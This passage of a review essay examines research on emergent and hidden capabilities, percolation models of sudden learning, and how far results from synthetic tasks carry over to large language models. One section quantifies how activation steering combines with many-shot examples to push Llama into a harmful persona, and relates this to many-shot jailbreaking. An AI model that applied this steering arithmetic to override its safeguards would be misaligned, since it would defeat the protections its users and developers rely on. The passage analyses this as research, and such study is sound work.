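All of these accounts measure what a model can do by its answers. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, work that Lubana and Tanaka supervised. They trained image models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. At first, the models drew something close to one of the training classes. Later, their output turned quite sharply towards the right combination. Lubana proposed that the model gains the capability at this turn, even though it still gives wrong answers.

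To check this, the researchers used two other ways of asking. One added the components for "blue" or "small" directly to the model's internal representation of the request. The other exaggerated the colour in the request, for example by raising the blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green. Both methods worked from about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary requests began to work at about 8,000 steps in some runs and failed in the others. Neither method worked much before 6,000 steps, which suggests that the methods did not supply the missing skill themselves.

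Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished model that reads the request and put it into earlier versions of the model. With this part swapped in, the model could draw the small blue circle from about the point in training when the other methods had begun to work. It seems that the model first learned to vary size and colour separately, and took longer to connect this skill to the form of the requests. "Capability" here means that some intervention can make the model produce the unseen combination, which is a different test from the linear readout used in the fine-tuning work.

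Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of celebrities. A model that had to combine "female" with "wearing a hat" never did so from ordinary prompts in 2 million training steps, but interventions on its internal representations could produce such images from about 500,000 steps. The model is small and uses only two labelled attributes, and Park and colleagues say their setup leaves out the hierarchical or relational structure that real concepts often have. If the result holds more widely, safety tests that rely on ordinary prompts will sometimes detect a capability late or miss it altogether.

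### Emergence as the learning of a regularity

The percolation paper defines emergence before trying to explain it. Lubana and colleagues say that a capability emerges with more data, computation or model size if performance on several tasks that need it improves discontinuously at the same time, and if this improvement coincides with the model learning some regularity in the process that generates the data.

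Physicists study a change such as freezing by choosing an order parameter, a quantity that measures the regularity that forms. For a crystal, it can be how well the bonds between neighbouring particles line up. Lubana and colleagues wanted equivalent measures for a neural network, so they built a language with known regularities and tracked each one.

Their language has 900 entities, which serve as subjects and objects, and 18,000 properties, both divided equally among 10 classes. The words that fill in the PCFG's parts of speech have to obey type constraints, rules about which words can go together. Relative constraints restrict which subjects and objects can go with a verb, so a telephone can't walk. Descriptive constraints restrict which descriptions fit an entity, so a telephone can't be tall. The training data connect an entity with only 270 of the 1,800 properties valid for its class,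 or 15%.

The researchers trained a small two-layer transformer on three tasks. In free generation, which made up 80% of the training data, the model produced any valid sentence. In unscrambling, it put shuffled words back in order, and in conditional generation, it wrote a sentence that included given words. Each training step used 128 new sentences, so the model almost never saw the same sentence twice.

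The model learned the language in phases. After about 100 steps, it was producing grammatical sentences, and the share of words it put in the right place when unscrambling began to rise. At around 1,000 steps, its score on relative constraints went from almost zero to almost perfect, and the loss fell sharply. Shortly afterwards, both unscrambling and conditional generation improved suddenly, and in unscrambling the gain came mainly from sentences that don't depend on descriptions. Because the loss is a continuous measure, Schaeffer's argument doesn't explain its sharp fall. The change at around 1,000 steps is also the clearest case of what the definition requires, although the tasks improved slightly after the model learned the regularity rather than at exactly the same time.

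Descriptive constraints took much longer. One in ten descriptions belongs to the right class, so a model choosing at random would score 10%. The score stayed a little above that until about 10,000 steps, then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps and reached 30–35%.

Lubana and colleagues argue that memorization can't account for that figure. They calculate that guessing contributes 10 percentage points and that memorizing every pair in the training data adds at most 15, because the data contain only 15% of the valid pairs. The ceiling is therefore 25%, and it is closer to 15 to 20% at 10,000 steps, when the model has seen many pairs too few times to memorize them. On this calculation, a model could exceed 25% only by inferring that an entity can have properties it never appeared with. But the calculation assumes that pairs are drawn at random. In free generation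 the model chooses the pair, so a model that produced only memorized pairs could in principle exceed the ceiling. Separate tests offer the argument some support, since the model assigned much lower probability to sentences that mixed classes than to valid ones.

### From scattered links to one large cluster

To explain the last phase, the researchers treat the data as a network that links each entity to the properties it has appeared with in training so far. Suppose "man" has appeared with "walks" and "stoic", "lawyer" with "walks", and "telephone" with "rings". "Lawyer" has never appeared with "stoic", but a path of three links connects them, through "walks" and "man". No path connects "lawyer" to "rings".

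In matrix form, with a row for each entity and a column for each property, the observed pairs are

| D | walks | stoic | rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The product DDᵀD, where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns exchanged, counts three-link routes. The entry for a stoic lawyer becomes 1, and the one for a ringing lawyer stays at 0. Multiplying further by DDᵀ counts longer routes, but none connects the lawyer to ringing unless new data add a link.

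Percolation theory describes when such scattered links join up. Let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties, and p the probability that any given link is present. Someone who arrives at a property along one link finds about p(|E| − 1) other links, each leading to a new entity. Each of these entities has about p(|K| − 1) links to further properties. Two hops therefore multiply the number of properties within reach by

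p²(|E| − 1)(|K| − 1).

If this is below 1, clusters stay small, and if it is above 1, one of them grows to include a large share of the network. The threshold is therefore p ≈ 1/√(|E||K|). Since there are |E||K| possible links, the number needed to reach the threshold is about √(|E||K|), or roughly 4,000 in this language. Splitting the network into ten separate classes doesn't change the total, because each class then needs about 400.

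Lubana and colleagues propose that the model begins to generalize when this large cluster forms. Training adds new links at a steady rate, so the number of steps before the transition should grow with the square root of the number of properties, doubling when there are four times as many properties.

The theory also predicts that the size of the largest cluster will bend rather than jump at the threshold, because the cluster starts growing from almost nothing. The score on descriptive constraints bends in much the same way. This supports the analogy but fits poorly with the paper's definition, which requires a discontinuous improvement. An earlier version of the paper required only a nonlinear improvement, which fits this phase better.

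### Predicting a shift and predicting a date

The researchers tested the prediction by varying the number of properties, |K|, from 14,800 to 38,800. For this 2.6-fold increase, the theory predicts a delay of about 60%. They divided the number of training steps by |K| raised to various powers and looked for the power that made the curves for different languages line up. That power was 0.5 for the descriptive type checks, as predicted. The point at which the model learned relative constraints didn't change, as one would expect if this is a separate regularity.

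The exponent of 0.5 is less exact than it looks, because the researchers judged the fit mostly by how well the curves overlapped. In the appendix to the earlier version, Lubana and colleagues report that an exponent between 0.5 and 1 best lines up the curves for one related measure, the average probability the model assigns to valid descriptions. They chose 0.5 because it aligned the transition points better.

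Unscrambling did not follow the prediction. The point at which the model began to unscramble descriptive sentences moved with an exponent of 1.5, so the same increase in properties delayed it about fourfold. A second method, which fitted two straight lines to each curve and took the point where they met, gave 1.4. When the researchers doubled the number of entities to 1,800, the exponent rose to about 2, while the type checks stayed at 0.5. They had no explanation for this, but suggest that the model has to learn a separate procedure for unscrambling in addition to the regularities, and that how hard this is depends on the language. The result limits the theory, because unscrambling is the kind of narrow task whose sudden improvement the definition was meant to explain.

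Even where the exponent fits, the theory predicts only how far a transition will shift when the data change, not when it will occur. About a quarter of the sentences describe an entity, so each training step supplies about 32 links, and the model passes 4,000 links after about 130 steps. But the last phase begins near step 10,000, so something other than the number of links must account for most of the delay.

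One possible answer is that a pair counts only after the model has seen it several times. In their calculation about memorization, Lubana and colleagues assume the model must see a pair at least four times. If the same applies here, and each descriptive sentence shows one pair at random, the large cluster would form after roughly 7,000 steps, which is much closer to what happened. But the wait would then grow with the number of properties to a power of about 0.85 over the range they tested, which doesn't match the predicted exponent.

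In practice, someone would have to observe one transition before using the theory to estimate how a change in the data would move it. That could help a developer who trains a series of similar models, but it is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know when a new kind of ability will first appear. Lubana and colleagues suggest a more direct approach: identify the regularity that a group of tasks shares and build a test for it. If the test detects that regularity early in a later training run, performance on the tasks should then improve.

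### Chance in training

This approach assumes that similar runs behave alike. In the percolation experiments they mostly did, with transitions falling in a similar range across three random starting points. Baherwani and colleagues found much more variation in models trained on natural text. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random starting points for each.

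In one of their tasks, the model sees a string, then most of the same string again, and has to predict the last item. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while others of the same size, trained in the same way, did. At 160 million weights and above, all ten learned it, but at different times. Larger models learned earlier on average. Even the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which is a continuous measure, rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next. These copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so the rise could have taken up to that many steps.

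They also looked for the cause. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own learned attention pattern. The researchers took the patterns of 16 heads from the first copy that could do the task and imposed them on the copy just before it. This restored most of the missing performance, so learning the right attention patterns seems to have been the main obstacle. The test somewhat favors this explanation, because they chose the 16 heads by how much each one helped on the same example. The result also differs from the hidden capabilities that Park and colleagues found, because the imposed patterns come from a later model that has already learned the task.

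Baherwani and colleagues tested the obstacle more directly in synthetic tasks where the correct pattern is known. With a long enough input, a transformer made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned almost at once when they nudged its attention towards the right positions. Adding attention heads also helped. They suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, so a larger model has more chances to find it, which would explain why larger models learn faster and more reliably.

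Chance differences between training runs may also explain how sudden gains in individual models can produce a smooth average. If three out of ten models of one size do a task perfectly and the rest can't do it at all, their average score is 30%. That average can rise gradually as more of the ten succeed at larger sizes, even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes sharp splits between runs alongside gradual curves for the whole population.

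None of this contradicts the percolation model. The structure of the data could set how long a model typically needs to learn an ability, while chance makes some runs faster or slower. Lubana and colleagues suggested testing their approach on the Pythia models in future work. Baherwani and colleagues used those models but did not run that test, because they traced abilities to attention patterns inside the network and did not try to predict the timing from a regularity in the text. They also studied only simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion weights. If the timing of more complex abilities varies as much between runs, the most a theory could predict before training is the chance that a model will have an ability by a given step.

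## Whether findings from synthetic tasks hold in large language models

A synthetic task can produce a ranking of designs, a mechanism or a quantitative law, and each needs different evidence to show that it holds in a large language model. A ranking is the claim that one network design learns better than another. Testing it requires training both designs from scratch on natural text, with the same data and equally careful tuning, and checking whether the order stays the same. A mechanism is an account of what happens inside the network, such as a wrapper over an old capability. Finding the same internal pattern in a model trained on natural text would be evidence that the mechanism transfers, preferably along with an experiment in which changing the pattern changes the behaviour. A law predicts numbers, so testing it requires fixing the formula in advance and comparing its predictions with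 measurements from the large model that were not used to fit it.

A ranking is the easiest kind of finding to transfer from a synthetic task to a large language model, because it can hold even if every score is different, whereas a law fails if its exponent is wrong for the large model.

### Ranking designs with small models

Allen-Zhu, who is not one of Lubana's collaborators, ran the largest test of transfer, which concerns rankings. In the 2025 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained models with fewer than 100 million weights on five synthetic tasks. In one task, the model sees a shuffled list of links between invented names and has to find the name several links after a given one, without writing down the steps in between.

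These tasks favoured Canon layers. In an ordinary transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, even when a token just needs to know what came immediately before it. A Canon layer adds a short direct route by mixing the activations h at position t with those at the three positions before it:

h′ₜ = w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃,

where training sets the w's. With these layers, transformers could follow chains of links at least twice as long.

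In the first test on natural text, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, Canon layers showed no clear benefit for standard transformers. The sequel in *Physics of Language Models* describes 64 training runs on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights. Sixteen of these compare Meta's Llama design with and without Canon layers. Models with the layers scored 1.3 to 2.9 points higher on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving. MMLU scores can change by 2 or 3 points between one saved copy of a model and the next, so the final scores alone would be weak evidence. Allen-Zhu therefore compared scores throughout training, and the 8-billion-weight model with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the final score of the model without them. At every model size, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks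 than the best run without them. The Canon version also used a modified signal for word position, so the gain is the combined effect of both changes.

Allen-Zhu also lists the predictions from the synthetic tasks and the results at each scale. Several predictions concern linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at every token.

| Prediction from synthetic tasks | 1.3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion weights, 1–2 trillion tokens |
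|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Held |
| With Canon layers, a reduced position signal helps on texts longer than those in training | Held | Held |
| Canon layers help simpler linear models more | Not visible | Mostly held |
| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model catches up with more elaborate ones | Too noisy to tell | Held |
| A smaller output gate improves two linear models | Not visible | Held, in unpublished runs |
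| Linear models are poor at retrieving facts from the prompt | Held, less clearly | Held |
| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly than transformers | All models failed | Almost all models failed |

Allen-Zhu's own entry reports the predicted order at every size, which is a slightly stronger claim than "mostly held". The order does hold for training loss. But at 3 billion weights, Canon layers raised Mamba2's benchmark average by 1.2 points and Gated DeltaNet's by only 0.5, although Mamba2 was predicted to gain the least.

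The prediction about retrieval held most clearly. Allen-Zhu gave each model five people's birth years, mixed into 500 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. Transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time, and linear models between 72 and 98%. The last prediction in the table remains untested because the models did too poorly to be ranked. When a question required one extra step, such as finding the birth year of someone born in the same year as another person, nearly every model did about as well as guessing.

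This is a good record, but anyone who had stopped testing Canon layers at 100 billion tokens would have seen no benefit and concluded that the finding didn't transfer. Allen-Zhu says the smaller experiment was too insensitive to detect the benefit, and the longer runs support that explanation for Canon layers. However, the same explanation could be used to defend a wrong prediction indefinitely if nobody can afford the experiment that would disprove it.

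Allen-Zhu also made the predictions, tested them and chose which ones to list. The code and results are public, so others can check them. The test concerns architecture, which is a more important limit for judging Lubana's work. A Canon layer is the same component in a small model and a large one, whereas the claims about fine-tuning and emergence concern what training does inside a network. Success with Canon layers makes synthetic tasks more credible in general, but it is little evidence that fine-tuning produces wrappers or that percolation explains sudden learning.

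### Breaking a ring of facts

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), which Lubana co-authored, tests a mechanism more directly. It studies knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace one fact with another. Earlier researchers had found that such edits can damage unrelated knowledge and reasoning, but had not explained why.

Nishi and colleagues invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three separate rings, each in a different random order. A fact in this world is something like "two places clockwise from entity 5 in the first ring is entity 90". They trained a two-layer transformer on such facts, and its internal representations of the entities formed rings too. Then they edited single facts. Their hypothesis was that an edit distorts the whole arrangement, and does so more when the new answer lies further from the old one.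 They measured distortion as

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖,

where D is a table of the distances between all pairs of entities inside the model before the edit, D′ is the same table afterwards, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a table.

Accuracy on facts that the editing method was supposed to preserve fell by about 2 percentage points when an edit moved an answer one place along the ring, by 67 points when it moved the answer two places, and by about 75 when it moved the answer three or four. The distortion also rose about twelvefold between one place and two, but only by about a quarter between two and four.

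To test real models, Nishi and colleagues used the months of the year, which also form a ring inside language models. They edited Llama 3 8B Instruct so that the month eight months after January became August, July or June instead of September, and made similar changes for the other months. They made 36 such edits for each distance between the new answer and the correct one. As that distance grew from one month to three, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark fell. They found similar results in Mamba, a model that doesn't use attention.

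The large models showed the effect in the direction the small model predicted, which is evidence of transfer. But the match is only qualitative. Llama's scores declined gradually, without the collapse between one place and two, and the experiment used a different editing method and many edits instead of one. It also tested only three distances. If distance had no effect, three scores would still be in the predicted order one time in six, although the second model's results make chance a less likely explanation.

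### Maps that form while a model reads

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), with Lubana as a joint first author, gave artificial prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had trained on ordinary text rather than synthetic data. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a grid, moved at random from each word to a neighbouring one, and gave the model the resulting list. The model, which was not shown the grid, had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word.

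With a long enough list, the model's internal representations of the words arranged themselves into a grid. The researchers measured this with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where h is the model's average representation of a word, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar representations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly. Simply copying pairs of words from earlier in the list did not explain the accuracy curve.

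The model sometimes kept the meanings it had already learned. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two main directions of variation in the representations still reflected the usual order of the week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. The model nevertheless learned to follow the scrambled order.

Park and colleagues also found that larger grids delayed the sudden improvement, and that the delay followed a power law. Lubana had suggested percolation as the explanation, since the model might need to see enough links for the grid to join up. But they call the analogy "still loose" and say a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least a hundred. The power law therefore does not yet confirm a prediction from the earlier percolation work.

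The study mostly carries over a way of doing experiments from synthetic tasks to large language models. It shows that a model trained on natural text can build a structure that researchers designed, and that they can watch it form. It is less clear whether the model does something similar when it reads an ordinary document. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that the maps form, but models often can't use them flexibly for other purposes. In some models the structure also appears early and then deteriorates as the prompt gets longer.

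### The same signal along a different axis

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues at the University of Tokyo used the same energy measure to compare a synthetic model with real ones in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026). They trained a one-layer transformer on two sets of invented entities, with the same relations among the members of each set. The model had to match an entity in the first set to the one that played the same role in the second, much as the Sun in the solar system corresponds to the proton in an atom.

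The model memorized the training facts first, then learned to combine two relations, and learned analogies last. Before it succeeded at analogies, the energy between matching entities fell, meaning their representations had moved closer together. The model could then find an entity's counterpart roughly by adding a fixed vector to that entity's representation.

Minegishi and colleagues next gave a small analogy problem to Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The energy again fell as the correct answer became more likely, but it fell from layer to layer as the model processed one prompt, instead of over the course of training as in the synthetic model. They regard the two declines as the same phenomenon.

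This match is weaker than it sounds, because the small-model result describes how a network acquires an ability over many weight updates, while the Gemma result describes how a trained network uses one with its weights fixed. The two could be related, but a fall in energy across layers does not show that Gemma learned analogies the way the small model did. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational and that experiments on the representations themselves would be a stronger test.

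The synthetic model's ability to combine relations improved steadily as the network grew, but its analogical reasoning did not. Networks of width 128 and 256 were more likely to learn analogical reasoning than those of width 64 or 512, and deeper networks did badly until the researchers adjusted the learning rate. When an ability is this sensitive to training settings, a trend across small models is a poor basis for predicting how a large one will behave.

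### From small transformers to a formula for Llama

The result in Lubana's work that comes closest to a quantitative law began with in-context learning. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on mixtures of tasks. In the simplest mixture, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of a fixed number of urns. A model can memorize the urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the urn's proportions from the balls it has just seen. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training urns, but only estimating works on a new urn. With a moderate number of urns, the transformers first learned to estimate and later switched to memorizing.

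The researchers described this as a contest between how well a strategy fits the data and how complicated it is. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C.

Here ΔL is how much better memorizing does on the training data, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The penalty is larger early in training, but the evidence for memorizing eventually outweighs it. The formula has three adjustable constants: γ, α and a third inside C.

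Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling C/ΔL would delay the switch fourfold. As the formula predicted, the delay grew faster than the number of tasks, although the last two switches the researchers observed departed from the predicted curve. Across many settings, the formula matched the transformers' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 on a regression task, where 1 is a perfect fit. It also worked in conditions the researchers had not used to fit the constants. But these were all small models on designed tasks, where two strategies explained nearly all of their behavior.

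Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, took a similar formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Lubana as last author. N became the number of examples in the prompt, and the competing strategies became competing personas. The model saw up to 128 questions about whether it would say a given statement, each with the answer that, for instance, a psychopathic character would give. The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to push it towards the persona. In simplified form, the log odds that the model adopts the persona are

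b + am + γN^(1−α),

where b reflects the model's initial reluctance and m is the strength of the steering.

Because the terms are added together, a little steering can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose the persona starts with a probability of 1%, which is a log odds of about −4.6, and 64 examples bring the probability to 50%. If α is 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, so steering that adds 2.3 to the log odds would halve the evidence required and reduce the number of examples needed to 16. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model produces it too. The formula estimates how many examples that takes.

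The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average across five personas. Bigelow and colleagues measured this on steering strengths they had left out when fitting the formula, so it is a proper test of whether steering and examples combine as the formula requires. It is a less demanding test of whether the formula holds generally, because the left-out data came from the same model and personas, and the researchers had chosen personas for which the whole change happens within 128 examples. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate values, since predictions that were all too low by the same proportion would correlate just as well. The researchers also tested Qwen and Gemma models of similar size.

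The synthetic work contributed the form of the equation, including the slow growth of evidence, but none of its constants. Earlier work on many-shot prompts had already found S-shaped curves and a power law, so the form was not entirely new. The prediction about adding steering to examples was new, and it is the closest quantitative match to a real model in this line of work.

### When a synthetic exam is a poor guide

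A synthetic test can also hide large differences between methods. In *CoPE*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of encoding word position in Llama-3-8B after training it further on long texts: the standard method, one that abruptly removed some slowly varying parts of the position signal, and their own, which faded those parts out. At 32,000 tokens, all three scored at least 97% on a popular synthetic test of finding an out-of-place sentence in a long text. On summarizing real documents of that length, the standard method scored 21.8 and their own scored 32.8.

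Synthetic scores were sometimes misleading. At 256,000 tokens, the abrupt method scored slightly higher than the new one on a set of synthetic recall tasks (36.9 to 34.0) but much lower on summarization (8.6 to 32.4). However, the new method scored higher on the odd-sentence test at the same length, as it did on summarization.

These results count against using synthetic tasks to test finished models, which is different from training models on them. A test that every model passes can't show which one is better. When researchers train small models on a synthetic task, they can make the task harder until the models differ, and measure how readily each design learns rather than what it already knows. So the failures that Li and colleagues found do not contradict the success with Canon layers. Allen-Zhu makes a similar complaint about tests with one odd sentence, on which linear models scored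 almost perfectly while failing to recall ordinary birth years.

The warning applies more directly to the experiments on word grids and analogies, which also give artificial prompts to already trained models. These experiments are meant to reveal a mechanism rather than rank models, but here too, a model may handle an artificial prompt differently from ordinary text.

### The gap to current systems

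Nearly all the evidence from real models comes from models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Developers of the leading commercial systems generally don't publish their models' sizes, but Allen-Zhu mentions two open models with 535 and 975 billion weights. The larger has about 120 times as many weights as an 8-billion-weight Llama, although it uses only some of them for each token. Both contain short-range connections related to Canon layers, which suggests that their developers found the idea useful, but this isn't evidence from a controlled comparison.

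The difference in training is at least as important. Allen-Zhu trained 8-billion-weight models on about a fifteenth as much text as was used for Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The word-grid study also mainly used a model without such training. The editing and persona experiments used chat models from 2024, which had been trained to follow instructions but without the long reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool use that current systems receive.

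That training could change the results. A model that writes out its reasoning can break a two-step question into two easy ones, so it may matter less whether its design lets it take both steps silently. The persona formula predicts the probability of an immediate "Yes" or "No", and a model that reasons before it answers may recognize how the examples are influencing it and refuse to follow them. Testing that would require fitting the formula to answers given after reasoning, with personas and models that were not used to choose its form.
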